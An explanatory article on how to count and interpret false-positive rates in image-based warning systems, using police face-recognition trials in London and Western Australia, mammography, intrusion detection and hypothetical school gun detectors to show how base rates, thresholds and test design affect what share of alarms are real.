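# Error Rates of Image Recognition in Warning Systems: Why a Small False-Positive Rate Matters and How to Test for It

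## How a classifier raises an alarm and how its mistakes are counted

In an image-based warning system, a program checks each picture from a camera or other sensor and raises an alarm if the picture appears to show a particular danger. Police forces use such systems to find wanted people in crowds, and other systems check for guns in schools, fire in warehouses or tumours in scans. The program is a classifier, which means it sorts its inputs into classes, in this case "event" and "no event". It can miss a real event or flag a harmless scene, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless scenes that it flags. A warning system may check millions of harmless scenes for every real event, so even a very low false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than the staff can handle.

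### From the camera to the alarm

Live face recognition, which police in Britain and Australia run from marked vans, is a well-documented example. A camera films passers-by, and software finds each face and converts it into a template, a list of numbers describing its features. The software compares this template with those of people on a watchlist and gives each comparison a similarity score. If the highest score passes a preset threshold, the system raises an alert. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, thresholds are set on a scale from 0 to 1, and some police systems use 0.6. After an alert, officers look at the two pictures and decide whether to approach the person. An alert is not by itself grounds for arrest, according to the Western Australian Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology*, a public account of a trial that ended in October 2026.

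The classifier outputs only a score. The system raises an alarm when that score crosses a threshold chosen by a person. With a different threshold, the same classifier will make different mistakes.

Matching a face to a watchlist is one of several image recognition tasks. In whole-image classification, the program gives the entire picture one score, for example for whether a scan contains a tumour. In object detection, it must also locate the object, usually by drawing a box around each suspected gun or flame and scoring each box. *Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022), a medical imaging guide written by a large consortium, lists confusion between such tasks among the main reasons developers report unsuitable measures. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) points out that detection, unlike whole-image classification, needs a rule for how closely a box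 must fit the real object to count as correct.

*A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (Dumitru and Spînu, 2026) describes a weapon detector for security cameras and reports a "mean average precision" of 0.947 as its main result. This number summarises how well the detector ranked and placed its boxes on a set of test pictures, where a box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box covered at least half of their combined area. A buyer cannot convert this number into false alarms per day.

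In watchlist matching, the system compares every face with every entry on the list. NIST, the US standards agency, approximates the false-positive rate of a search as the number of entries multiplied by the false match rate of a single comparison. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) applies the same scaling to a product for British police. At one threshold, the expected rate is one false alert per 5,700 passers-by with 18,000 pictures on the list, and one per 57,000 with 1,800 pictures. A false-positive rate for face search is therefore hard to interpret unless the length of the list is also given.

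Warning systems often add a further stage between the score and the alarm. Dumitru and Spînu's system does not treat a detection in a single video frame as an event, because a fire detector also reacts to clouds, steam and grey surfaces. It filters the detections and requires confirmation over several frames, which cut its false-alarm rate for fire and smoke from 52% to 4%. An evaluator therefore has to check whether a quoted error rate is for the classifier alone or for the whole system.

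### The four outcomes

Each judgement has one of four outcomes. A true positive is a real event that the system flags, and a false negative is a real event that it misses. A false positive is a harmless case that it flags, and a true negative is a harmless case that it does not flag. The counts below are invented and describe a camera at a gate that checks 100,000 people, of whom 100 carry a gun.

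| | Gun | No gun | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 (true positives) | 999 (false positives) | 1,089 |
| No alarm | 10 (false negatives) | 98,901 (true negatives) | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Four rates follow from the table:

- Sensitivity, the share of real events that the system flags, is 90 / 100 = 90%. Other names for it are recall, hit rate and true-positive rate.
- The false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases that it flags, is 999 / 99,900 = 1%. Medical papers usually give the complement, 99%, and call it specificity.
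- Precision, the share of alarms that are real, is 90 / 1,089 = 8.3%.
- Accuracy, the share of all judgements that are correct, is (90 + 98,901) / 100,000 = 99.0%.

Sensitivity uses only the "gun" column and the false-positive rate only the "no gun" column, so neither changes merely because guns become rarer. Precision does change, because it uses both columns. Some writers use "false alarm rate" to mean the false-positive rate (1% here), while others use it to mean the share of alarms that are false (92% here).

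Accuracy is the figure most often advertised, but it is close to worthless for rare events. If someone unplugs the camera, the system never raises an alarm. It misses all 100 guns but is right about the other 99,900 people, so its accuracy is 99.9%, higher than that of the working system. In general, a classifier that always answers "no event" has an accuracy of one minus the base rate, where the base rate is the share of cases in which the event is present. Bulgakov and Turchin (2026) derive this in *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction*, their work on predicting cardiac arrests in hospital.

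The problem is much older than computers. In 1884 John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps began to issue tornado forecasts for eighteen regions, and claimed that between 95.6% and 98.6% of them were correct. He made 2,803 forecasts, and the National Weather Service's *The Start of Tornado Forecasts* notes that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been right in 98.2% of cases. According to *Finley Tornados*, a page from the Australian weather research centre CAWCR, he forecast 100 tornadoes, of which 28 occurred, and missed another 23. His accuracy was 96.6%, lower than if he had always forecast "no tornado", even though that would have missed all 51 tornadoes.

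One common fix is balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. It gives the unplugged camera 50%, as it should. But it gives the working camera 94.5%, even though eleven of every twelve alarms at that gate are false. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), a paper on software for detecting early esophageal cancer, warns that balanced accuracy can overstate a system's usefulness in this way.

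### The decision unit

Every error rate is a rate per decision unit, the item that the classifier judges once. The decision unit in the table is a person. Counting video frames or minutes instead would have given different rates.

*Event Detection in Videos* (Zakharova, Bouwmans and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes judgements per pixel, per frame and per clip, and says developers must define the four outcomes afresh for each application. In its example of counting how many people entered a scene, someone who leaves and comes back counts twice if the event is "a person enters the field of view", but only once if it is "a new person enters".

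Suppose a camera records 25 frames a second and a pedestrian takes four seconds to walk past, appearing in 100 frames. If the classifier wrongly flags one of those frames, the error rate for this pedestrian is 1% when counted per frame and 100% when counted per person. An evaluator cannot convert one rate into the other by simple multiplication, because errors cluster. An umbrella that resembles a rifle in one frame will probably resemble one in the next.

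The National Physical Laboratory counted "recognition opportunities", each of which was one person passing once through the area the cameras covered. The software logged each unbroken run of frames showing a face. When someone passed behind an obstacle or appeared on two cameras, the testers merged the runs into a single opportunity.

The Australian trial shows how much the choice of denominator matters. Between 22 June and 31 October 2026, the Western Australian Police Force scanned 1,380,882 faces in 100 deployments. The system raised 292 alerts, 9 of them incorrect. That is 0.00065% of faces, the figure the force published. It is also 3% of alerts, or one mistake for every eleven deployments, or about one a fortnight. All of these figures are correct, but the first describes the risk to a passer-by, while an officer responding to an alert needs the second. The published counts do not include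 people on the list who walked past without an alert, so nobody can compute the system's sensitivity from them.

### From a rate to a frequency

People who staff a warning system experience false alarms per shift or per day, which is the false-alarm frequency. The conversion is

false alarms per day = false-positive rate × harmless decision units per day.

If 5,000 people a day pass the hypothetical gate, a false-positive rate of 1% means 50 false alarms a day. A classifier that judges single frames makes far more decisions, and each one can be wrong. At 25 frames a second, one camera produces 2.16 million frames a day, so even a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 means about 22 wrongly flagged frames a day, or about 2,200 at a site with a hundred cameras. Grouping neighbouring frames into one alarm will reduce the number that reaches the staff, but the size of the reduction has to be measured.

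About 24,000 people walked past the police cameras in Oxford Street on one day in July 2022. At the laboratory's expected rate of 1 in 5,700, a crowd of that size would produce about four false alerts. With the shorter watchlist, crowds of that size would produce about one false alert every two or three days.

For sensors that run continuously, testers often count false alarms per hour instead of calculating a false-positive rate. *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions* (2026), a paper on software that detects when someone covers or tampers with a camera, reports false alarms per camera-hour. Its test could only establish that the true figure was probably below 0.33. At that limit, each camera would raise 7.9 false alarms a day, and a hundred cameras would raise nearly 800.

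A low false-positive rate does not by itself determine how many of the alarms will be real. POST reports that 2,067 of 2,077 alerts from the Metropolitan Police's system in 2024–25 were true, with a false-positive rate of 0.0003%. The British Transport Police tried live face recognition at London railway stations and scanned over 330,000 faces, with one false alert and no correct ones, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), the campaign group Big Brother Watch's summary of a newspaper report. That is also a false-positive rate of about 0.0003%. One false alert is too few to estimate the rate precisely, but nothing suggests that the station system flagged innocent people more often. Precision was 99.5% in the first case and zero in the second. Precision also depends on the share of wanted people among those who walked past. The next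 section explains how Bayes' rule combines that share with the error rates.

### The ROC curve

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the system miss more real events. The National Physical Laboratory measured this trade-off for the Corsight system. It used video from five police deployments in London and Cardiff, where 401 recruits each walked through the ordinary crowd about ten times. The testers ran the video once with the recruits' pictures on the watchlist, to measure sensitivity, and once without them, to measure false positives. The watchlist held about 180,000 other pictures, far more than police normally use, which made false positives frequent enough to count.

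| Threshold | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 1.20% | 48 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 0.52% | 21 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 0.17% | 7 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 0.05% | 2 |
| 63 | 83.1% | 0.00% | 0 |

Plotting these rows with the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and sensitivity on the vertical axis gives part of a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The full curve starts at the lower left, where the threshold is so high that the system flags nothing, and ends at the upper right, where it flags everything. The curve for random guessing follows the diagonal, while a good classifier's curve rises steeply at the left edge and then runs along the top.

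Developers often summarize the curve of sensitivity against false-positive rate by the area under it (AUC). A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. The AUC equals the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen real event a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless case, so it measures how well the classifier ranks cases.

The area under the curve averages sensitivity over every false-positive rate, including rates too high for a practical warning system. British police guidance suggests a false-positive rate below 1 in 1,000 for most uses of live face recognition, and the part of the graph to the left of that limit makes up only one thousandth of the total area. A hypothetical system A detects nothing until its false-positive rate reaches 1 in 1,000 and detects every event beyond that. Its area is 0.999, but it is useless within the limit. A hypothetical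 system B detects 80% of events with no false positives and can only guess at the rest. Its area is only 0.9, but it is the better choice because it detects most events within the limit.

The area under the ROC curve does not depend on how rare the event is. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), on tools that predict violent crime, points out that a tool can have the same area in two settings while the share of its flags that are correct differs greatly. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) recommends a graph of precision against sensitivity for rare events. This graph is an improvement, but the area under its curve is still an average over thresholds that nobody will use, and it holds only for the base rate in the test data.

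A better remedy is to look only at the part of the curve where the system will operate. *Partial AUC Maximization from Positive-unlabeled Data* (2026) recommends the area over a limited range of false-positive rates for uses such as medical screening, where a false positive may lead to an unnecessary biopsy. An even simpler method is to fix the false-positive rate and compare miss rates. According to Biometric Update's *NEC facial recognition takes top score*, NIST ranks face-search programs by the share of listed people they miss when the false-positive rate is 0.003. A buyer can ask any vendor for the miss rate at a false-positive rate that suits the site.

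### Sensors other than cameras

The same arithmetic applies to sensors that don't use visible light. Zakharova and colleagues apply the same four outcomes to infrared video, where low contrast and noise are the main difficulties. The ROC curve comes from radar, where engineers had to decide how strong an echo must be before an operator treats it as an aircraft. The decision unit may be one patch of sky in one sweep of a radar beam, one frequency band for one second in a radio receiver, or a few seconds of sound from a microphone used to detect gunshots. In each case, the system produces a score, somebody sets a threshold, and the evaluator counts the four outcomes.

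An evaluator first writes down the event and the decision unit, then uses the base rate to estimate what share of alarms will be real. Next, the evaluator measures the error rates, with enough harmless data to support a claim of a very low false-positive rate, and tests the system under unfamiliar conditions and against people who try to fool it. It makes sense to set the threshold and add a second sensor or a human check only after these steps. A field trial comes last, before anyone acts on the alarms.

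## Working out what share of alarms will be real

A buyer can estimate a system's precision (the share of its alarms that are real) before installing it, using rough figures for the base rate, the sensitivity and the false-positive rate.

### Counting cases

Statistics textbooks often explain the calculation with breast screening, using round numbers. Suppose that 1% of the women screened have breast cancer, and that mammograms have a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10% (a specificity of 90%). Of every 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and the test flags 8 of them. It also flags 10% of the 990 women without cancer, which is 99 women. Of the 107 women with a positive result, 8 have cancer, so the precision is about 7.5%. Most people guess a much higher figure when they first see the problem.

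The test does provide information, since a woman with a positive result is more than seven times as likely to have cancer as the average woman who attends. But there are 99 healthy women for every woman with cancer, so the 10% of healthy women who test positive outnumber the 80% of women with cancer who do.

Developers usually test a classifier on a collection with a far higher share of events than it will meet in use, because otherwise they would have too few events to measure its sensitivity. If half of 1,000 test cases had cancer, mammography with the same error rates would flag 400 of the 500 women with cancer and 50 of the 500 without. Its precision would be 89%, although only the mix of cases has changed. A buyer should therefore ignore a precision figure from a vendor's test set and recalculate it from the sensitivity, the false-positive rate and the site's base rate.

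### Bayes' rule

The same calculation works with proportions instead of counts:

precision = (base rate × sensitivity) / (base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate).

This is Bayes' rule. The top line is the share of all decision units that contain an event and trigger an alarm. The bottom line is the share that trigger an alarm, with or without an event. For the mammogram, the top is 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008 and the bottom is 0.008 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.107. Dividing the top by the bottom again gives 7.5%.

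For rare events, comparing the false-positive rate with the base rate gives a rough upper limit on the share of alarms that will be real. If the two rates are equal, at most about half of the alarms will be real, even if the system never misses an event. If the false-positive rate is a hundred times the base rate, at most about 1% will be.

The base rate and the error rates must refer to the same decision unit. If a classifier judges one minute of video at a time, the evaluator needs the share of minutes in which a gun is visible, not the share of days or schools. The evaluator can estimate this from incident records and results from similar sites, and an estimate within a factor of ten is often enough. For example, if the low estimate gives a precision of 0.1% and the high one gives 1%, almost every alarm will be false in either case. For some events, such as a nuclear attack, nobody knows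 the base rate even roughly.

### Odds and the likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule is easier to use with odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it is present divided by the probability that it is not, so a probability of 1% is the same as odds of 1 to 99. In this form the rule is

odds after the alarm = odds before the alarm × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate. To derive it, divide the share of units that give true alarms (base rate × sensitivity) by the share that give false alarms ((1 − base rate) × false-positive rate).

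The mammogram has a likelihood ratio of 80% / 10% = 8. A positive result raises the odds of cancer from 1:99 to 8:99, which is a probability of 7.5%. The gate camera in the previous section had a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, so its likelihood ratio was 90. One person in 1,000 carried a gun, so an alarm raised the odds from 1:999 to 90:999, which is a probability of 8.3%. The camera's likelihood ratio was about eleven times the mammogram's, but guns at the gate were a tenth as common as cancer among the women, so the two had nearly the same precision.

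A buyer can also start from the precision that the site needs and work out how good the classifier has to be:

required likelihood ratio = (target / (1 − target)) × ((1 − base rate) / base rate).

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, by the mathematician Marco Pollanen, proves this bound. Pollanen writes the precision with Bayes' rule, then divides the top and bottom of the fraction by the share of units that give false alarms. This leaves only the prior odds and the likelihood ratio, and solving for the likelihood ratio gives the formula. The derivation does not depend on how the classifier works, so the bound holds for neural networks, points-based questionnaires and human judges.

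| Base rate | Ratio needed for 10% precision | For 50% | For 90% | Highest false-positive rate that allows 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 | 9 | 81 | 11% |
| 1 in 100 | 11 | 99 | 891 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 111 | 999 | 8,991 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 111,111 | about 1 million | about 9 million | 0.0001% |

The last column assumes that the system detects every event. Sensitivity cannot exceed 100%, so a system that already detects half of all events can at most double its likelihood ratio by detecting more. Cutting its false-positive rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 would multiply the ratio by 1,000. For very rare events, nearly all of the improvement has to come from lowering the false-positive rate.

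Pollanen applies the bound to the questionnaires and scoring tools that American courts use to decide whether to hold a defendant before trial. In most places, between 2% and 5% of released defendants are rearrested for a violent felony before trial. At a base rate of 3%, a "high risk" label needs a likelihood ratio of 32 to be right half the time, and Pollanen estimates that current tools achieve between 2 and 6. At those ratios, about 6% to 16% of the labels would be correct, so a court would have to detain about 6 to 17 people to prevent one violent offence.

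Rescaling the scores so that the stated probabilities match the observed ones does not help. Pollanen proves that if the rescaling keeps people in the same order, each threshold on the old scale has a matching threshold on the new one with the same sensitivity and false-positive rate, and therefore the same likelihood ratio.

Pollanen acknowledges that none of this mathematics is new. The target of 50%, which Pollanen takes by analogy from the legal standard of "more likely than not", is more open to dispute, because the right target depends on what people do after an alarm.

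### Millions of judgements and very few events

Computer security engineers faced this problem before most camera users did. They had built programs that read a computer's activity logs and raised an alarm when a record looked like part of a break-in. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Stefan Axelsson imagined a small network with a million log records and two break-ins a day, where each break-in left traces in ten records. The base rate was therefore 20 records in a million, or 1 in 50,000.

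Suppose a detector flagged all 20 of those records and only 1 in 100,000 of the harmless ones. It would flag 20 records correctly and about 10 wrongly each day, a precision of about 67%. If it found only 70% of the intrusion records, its precision would fall to 58%. But if it flagged all 20 and 1 in 1,000 harmless records, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day, and its precision would be 2%. Axelsson concluded that the false-positive rate limits an intrusion detector's performance more than its ability to recognise attacks does.

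That network suffered two attacks a day, while a gun detector in a school may run for decades without a gun appearing. In a hypothetical example, a company runs 7,000 school cameras, and its software makes one judgement per camera per minute. It flags one harmless minute in a million. Once a year, a gun appears on one of the cameras for one minute, and the software detects it.

The cameras make 7,000 × 1,440 = 10.08 million judgements a day, so the network raises about 10 false alarms a day, or roughly 3,700 a year. Only one alarm a year is real, so the precision is about 0.03%. The same calculation can be done with odds. Multiplying the odds before an alarm, 1 to 3.7 billion, by the likelihood ratio of a million gives odds of 1 to about 3,700. For half of the alarms to be real, the software could wrongly flag only one harmless minute in 3.7 billion. Even if the gun stayed in view for ten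 minutes and the software flagged each one, the precision per judgement would be below 0.3%.

A single customer might not notice the problem for some time. Each camera raises a false alarm about once every two years, so a month's demonstration on one camera has about a 4% chance of producing at least one. A school with 50 cameras would have about 26 false alarms a year, or one a fortnight. If the guns were spread evenly over the network's 140 such schools, a gun would appear at each school about once in 140 years.

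Requiring several suspicious signs before an alarm does not guarantee a low false-positive rate. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, considers a system that checks each person against 1,000 indicators, such as places visited or purchases made, and flags anyone who matches at least 15. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching any given indicator, so they match five on average and have about a 0.023% chance of matching at least 15. The chance of matching 15 particular indicators is far smaller, about 1 in 3 × 10³⁴, but the system accepts any 15. In a city of a million innocent people, it would flag about 226. If the city also contained ten real targets and the system caught all of them, about 4% of its flags would be correct.

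### Face recognition in London's streets and stations

The two London police forces compared in the previous section used the same threshold but got opposite results, so the comparison is close to a natural experiment on the effect of the base rate.

The Metropolitan Police, which covers nearly all of London, scanned 3,147,436 faces between September 2024 and September 2025. The force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) counts 962 arrests from these deployments.

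British Transport Police, which covers the railways, began its trial at London Bridge station on 11 February 2026, according to Public Sector Executive's *British Transport Police launch six month live facial recognition trial*. The system scanned more than 500,000 faces in six months. It raised one alert, which was false, according to Slashdot's *500K Facial Recognition Scans at UK Stations Yield Zero Arrests* (2026), summarising a Guardian report. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, puts the cost at £320,000.

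A third set of figures comes from a pilot in Croydon, south London, where the Metropolitan Police fixed cameras to lampposts and similar structures at both ends of the high street. More than 470,000 people walked past the cameras during the pilot, which ran from October 2025 to March 2026. The force's own report, *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*, lists 173 arrests and one false alert. It does not give the total number of alerts, but if each arrest followed a correct alert, there were at least 173 correct ones. *England*, a review of police face recognition by the civil liberties group Statewatch, says the full evaluation was still unpublished in June 2026.

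| | Metropolitan Police, one year | Croydon pilot | Rail trial, six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | 3,147,436 | over 470,000 | over 500,000 |
| Correct alerts | 2,067 | at least 173 | 0 |
| False alerts | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| False alerts per million faces | 3.2 | about 2 | about 2 |
| Precision | 99.5% | at least 99.4% | 0% |

Croydon and the stations are the closest match. In each, the cameras scanned about half a million faces and made one mistake. Officers arrested 173 people in Croydon, but no alert at the stations led to an arrest.

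Before the trial, British Transport Police told the public that about 1 in 230,000 recognitions had been wrong in the Metropolitan Police's experience. If that is a rate per face, the half a million faces scanned in the trial should have produced about two false alerts, and they produced one. The Metropolitan Police's false-positive rate on the streets was a fair guide to the stations, but its precision was not. At its rate of one correct alert per 1,500 faces, the station cameras would have produced more than 300 correct alerts.

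### Why the stations produced no correct alerts

A difference in settings does not seem to explain the result. British Transport Police used a threshold of 0.64. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), which records every deployment from January to mid-October, lists 0.64 throughout, and Biometric Update's *London police tout success of FRT* gives the same figure for 2024. (POST's figure of 0.6 may be rounded.) British Transport Police used NEC's NeoFace software. The Metropolitan Police's record does not name its software, so a difference in software remains possible.

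The watchlists differed. The Metropolitan Police's lists held about 14,900 to 18,800 people in 2026. British Transport Police used only its own custody photographs and listed only people it was interested in, and Transport for London describes the list as confined to serious offences such as robbery, knife crime and sexual assault. The force's published description of the trial does not include the number of people on the list, but it was probably much shorter than the Metropolitan Police's. A shorter list means that fewer passers-by are on it, and it should also mean fewer false alerts, so the station system may have made more mistakes per comparison than the street system.

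The rate of correct alerts also depends on location. The Metropolitan Police chose Croydon because it is a crime hotspot, while large stations fill with commuters and tourists. In Croydon on 16 April 2026, the force's system raised 18 correct alerts among 12,510 faces, or about one per 700. In Leicester Square on 6 August, with almost the same threshold and list length, it raised one among 28,189.

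Other forces have seen similar differences. The Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) lists four city-centre deployments in December 2025 and January 2026, with 40 alerts among about 74,000 faces. At Manchester Airport, a watchlist of the same size produced two alerts on one day and none on another. Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial Scanned 1.38 Million Faces* (2026) reports that police in Western Australia scanned 223,749 faces at the Perth Royal Show, an annual fair, and received 15 alerts, or one per 15,000 faces. The rate for the whole trial was one per 4,700.

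Wanted people may also have stayed away. British Transport Police published the dates and locations of its deployments in advance, put up signs, and offered routes that avoided the cameras. Or the system may have performed worse on a station concourse and missed listed people who did walk past. The published figures are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

The station results are also incomplete. Police Professional's *BTP expands facial recognition trial to Underground* (2026) reports that the force moved some deployments to Underground stations in August and extended the trial until November. No final count appears to be public yet.

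### Two error rates from the same ten mistakes

Like the Australian police, the Metropolitan Police can truthfully report two error rates. Its ten false alerts were 0.0003% of the faces scanned and 0.48% of the alerts, and the force put the smaller figure in its press release. Its deployment record also calculates the rate per face. In Croydon on 9 January 2026, one of nine alerts was false, or 11%, but the record gives that day's false-alert rate as 0.01%. The campaign group Civil Liberties Australia disputes how the Australian police calculated their per-face rate.

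A force that plans to use the same software elsewhere can take the rate per face as a starting point and adjust it for the length of its watchlist. It cannot carry over the rate per alert, because that depends on how many listed people will walk past. The rate per alert has also changed greatly in London, where South East Londoner reports that the false share of the Metropolitan Police's alerts fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025. Better software, a higher threshold, or deployments in places where more listed people pass could each produce such a fall. The percentages alone do not show how much each contributed.

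Precision also depends on what counts as a real event. These records count an alert as "true" if the person is on the watchlist, but a watchlist also includes people the police only want to check, such as sex offenders under court orders. Big Brother Watch (2025) pointed out that most of the people flagged by the Metropolitan Police were not wanted for arrest. The 962 arrests were 46% of all alerts, so if only arrests counted as real events, precision would be about 46% instead of 99.5%. Outside Tooting Broadway station on 26 March 2026, all 15 alerts were correct matches, but officers arrested two people and took no action on twelve of the alerts.

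### Listed people who pass unnoticed

The figures from the two London forces, like the Australian ones, leave out people on the watchlist who walked past without an alert. An evaluator can calculate precision without counting them, but not sensitivity or the base rate. If the Metropolitan Police's system has a sensitivity of 80%, about 2,580 listed people passed its cameras during the year and it missed about 520 of them. If its sensitivity is 40%, about 5,170 passed and it missed about 3,100. Its precision is 99.5% in both cases. The uncertainty is greater at the stations, because there would be zero correct alerts whether no listed person came or the system missed everyone who did. To measure sensitivity, the police would have to add volunteers to the watchlist and send them past the cameras, as the National Physical Laboratory did in its tests.

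### When low precision is acceptable

Screening for rare events can still be worthwhile when most alarms are false. How much precision a system needs depends on how the burden of responding to a false alarm compares with the harm of missing a real event. In the textbook example, 99 healthy women receive a positive mammogram for every 8 women with cancer who do. Many people would accept another scan as the next step in order to find the 8 cancers early, but nobody would accept surgery.

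The same is true of the 7,000 cameras. If each alarm sends a picture to someone who looks at it for thirty seconds, the network's ten false alarms a day take five minutes to check, and a precision of 0.03% is tolerable at that stage. The same software would cause about 3,700 needless lockdowns a year if each alarm locked down a school and summoned armed police.

An evaluator should check how much time the response to a false alarm takes and how much harm it does, because either may be greater than planned. Of the ten people whom the Metropolitan Police's system falsely flagged in a year, officers never stopped four and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that eight of the ten were black. But South East Londoner describes a man named Thompson who took the force to court over an earlier misidentification.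 Officers held him for 30 minutes, demanded his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him, although he had shown them several identity documents.

Operators can also raise the base rate by choosing whom or what to screen. If doctors used the same mammogram only on women with symptoms, and 10% of those women had cancer, a positive result would raise the odds of cancer from 1:9 to 8:9. Precision would rise from 7.5% to 47%. Police do something similar when they send camera vans to crime hotspots. But the system will miss events among the people and places it doesn't screen.

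Targeting works less well when the classifier relies on records that earlier targeting produced. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* models a tool that counts marks on a person's record, such as past arrests. In a heavily policed group, people who will never commit a violent offence collect more of these marks, so the tool wrongly flags more of them. The best precision the tool can reach is therefore lower for that group than for a less policed group, even if both offend at the same rate. The proof assumes that people who offend collect marks at the same rate in both groups. Pollanen notes that the gap narrows if offenders in the heavily policed group collect more.

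For extremely rare events, targeting alone is seldom enough. Suppose the school network kept only the tenth of its cameras that cover entrances, 700 in all, and every gun still passed one of them. False alarms would fall from ten a day to one, which is still nearly 370 a year for each real gun.

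## Measuring the error rates of a vision system

An estimate of precision depends on the classifier's measured sensitivity and false-positive rate. To measure both, a tester runs the classifier on pictures with known contents and counts the mistakes. The order of the steps matters whether a buyer commissions the test or reads a vendor's, because many misleading results come from making decisions after seeing the answers.

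### Building the test

The tester first writes down the event to be detected and the decision unit. For a school gun detector, the unit might be one minute of video from one camera, and the event might be "a gun is visible to a careful viewer at any point in the minute". The tester must also decide in advance whether the event includes awkward cases, such as a police officer's holstered pistol, a toy, or a rifle printed on a T-shirt. A tester who decides these cases after the test can turn a false alarm into a correct one by widening the definition.

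The next step is to collect two sets of recordings, one of harmless activity and one of the events the system should detect. Harmless recordings can come from the site's own cameras over ordinary weeks, including nights, rain and sports days. Recordings of real events are usually too scarce, so actors stage the events with replica guns. The two sets need not be in a realistic proportion, as long as the tester reports sensitivity and the false-positive rate separately and nobody quotes the precision for the combined set, which depends on that proportion.

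A set of harmless test images is too easy if it is full of empty corridors. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of harder cases by asking multimodal models, which take both pictures and text as input, whether a named object was present in a photograph. The model InstructBLIP wrongly answered "yes" for 18% of absent objects chosen at random, and for 51% of absent objects chosen because they often appear alongside the things in the picture. Its sensitivity was 95% in both cases. Newer models do better, but the choice of harmless cases still affects the result.

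A test set of only umbrellas, drills and other lookalikes would overstate the false-positive rate. Unbroken recordings from the site contain easy and hard scenes in roughly the proportions that occur in use. Lookalikes are also worth testing, but as a separate set with its own result.

None of the test pictures should have been used in training, because the classifier may have memorised them. Barz and Denzler (2020), in *Do We Train on Test Data?*, found that 3.3% of the test pictures in CIFAR-10 and 10% of those in CIFAR-100, two popular collections of small photographs, had a copy or near-copy among the training pictures. This mistake is easy to make with video, because a developer who shuffles frames before dividing them will put one frame in training and its almost identical neighbour in the test. Dividing the footage by camera, day and person avoids this. Outsiders cannot check what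 a large multimodal model was trained on, so the safest test pictures are new ones that have never been online.

Next, people determine whether each recording shows a gun. At least two reviewers should label it independently, without seeing the classifier's output, because a reviewer who knows that the system raised an alarm will look harder for a gun. A third reviewer should settle disagreements.

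The tester then fixes the threshold using recordings set aside for that purpose. When the National Physical Laboratory tested the Corsight system, it counted two false alerts at a threshold of 60 and none at 63. A buyer who skipped this step might choose 63 because of that result and then quote zero as the system's false-positive rate. The buyer would be using the same data to choose the threshold and to judge it, and fresh data would probably produce some false alerts.

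Finally, the tester runs the system once and reports the software version and the number of false positives, harmless units, misses and events at that threshold. Recordings that the software failed to process stay in the count. If the developer sees the mistakes, fixes them and runs the test again, the second result no longer measures performance on unseen data. The tester then needs a new test set, or a hidden one that the developer never sees.

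### What benchmark scores measure

Developers more often advertise scores on public benchmarks. In ImageNet, the best-known test of general image recognition, a classifier chooses one of 1,000 labels for each of 50,000 photographs. The best published models have chosen the expected label about 91% of the time since 2022. A common benchmark for multimodal models is MMMU, a collection of college-level questions about charts, diagrams and other pictures. OpenAI reported 84.2% for GPT-5 in August 2025. That November, Google reported 81.0% for Gemini 3 Pro on MMMU-Pro, a harder version with up to ten possible answers per question. Models released in 2026 have probably scored higher.

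None of these scores can be converted into a false-positive rate. Every ImageNet photograph is supposed to show one of the 1,000 listed things, so the classifier cannot report that none of them is present, which is the right answer almost all the time in a warning system. Three of the labels are "revolver", "rifle" and "assault rifle". Mistaking a rifle for an assault rifle lowers the score as much as mistaking an umbrella for a rifle, although only the second mistake would cause a false alarm at a school. An MMMU score mostly reflects knowledge and reasoning, and is even less useful for estimating how often a model would report a gun in an empty corridor.

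An evaluator can measure a multimodal model's false-positive rate directly by asking it one fixed question, such as "Is a gun visible?", about thousands of harmless pictures from the site and counting the wrong answers. The wording acts like a threshold, because "Could this be a gun?" will probably draw more positive answers than "Is this definitely a gun?". The evaluator should therefore fix the wording and the model version before the test.

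### Wrong labels set a floor

The people who label test pictures also make mistakes. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) examines such mistakes in ten widely used test sets. Trained models flagged examples where a confident prediction disagreed with the label, and paid checkers confirmed about half of these suspected errors. The paper estimates that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, and about 6% in ImageNet's 50,000 test photographs.

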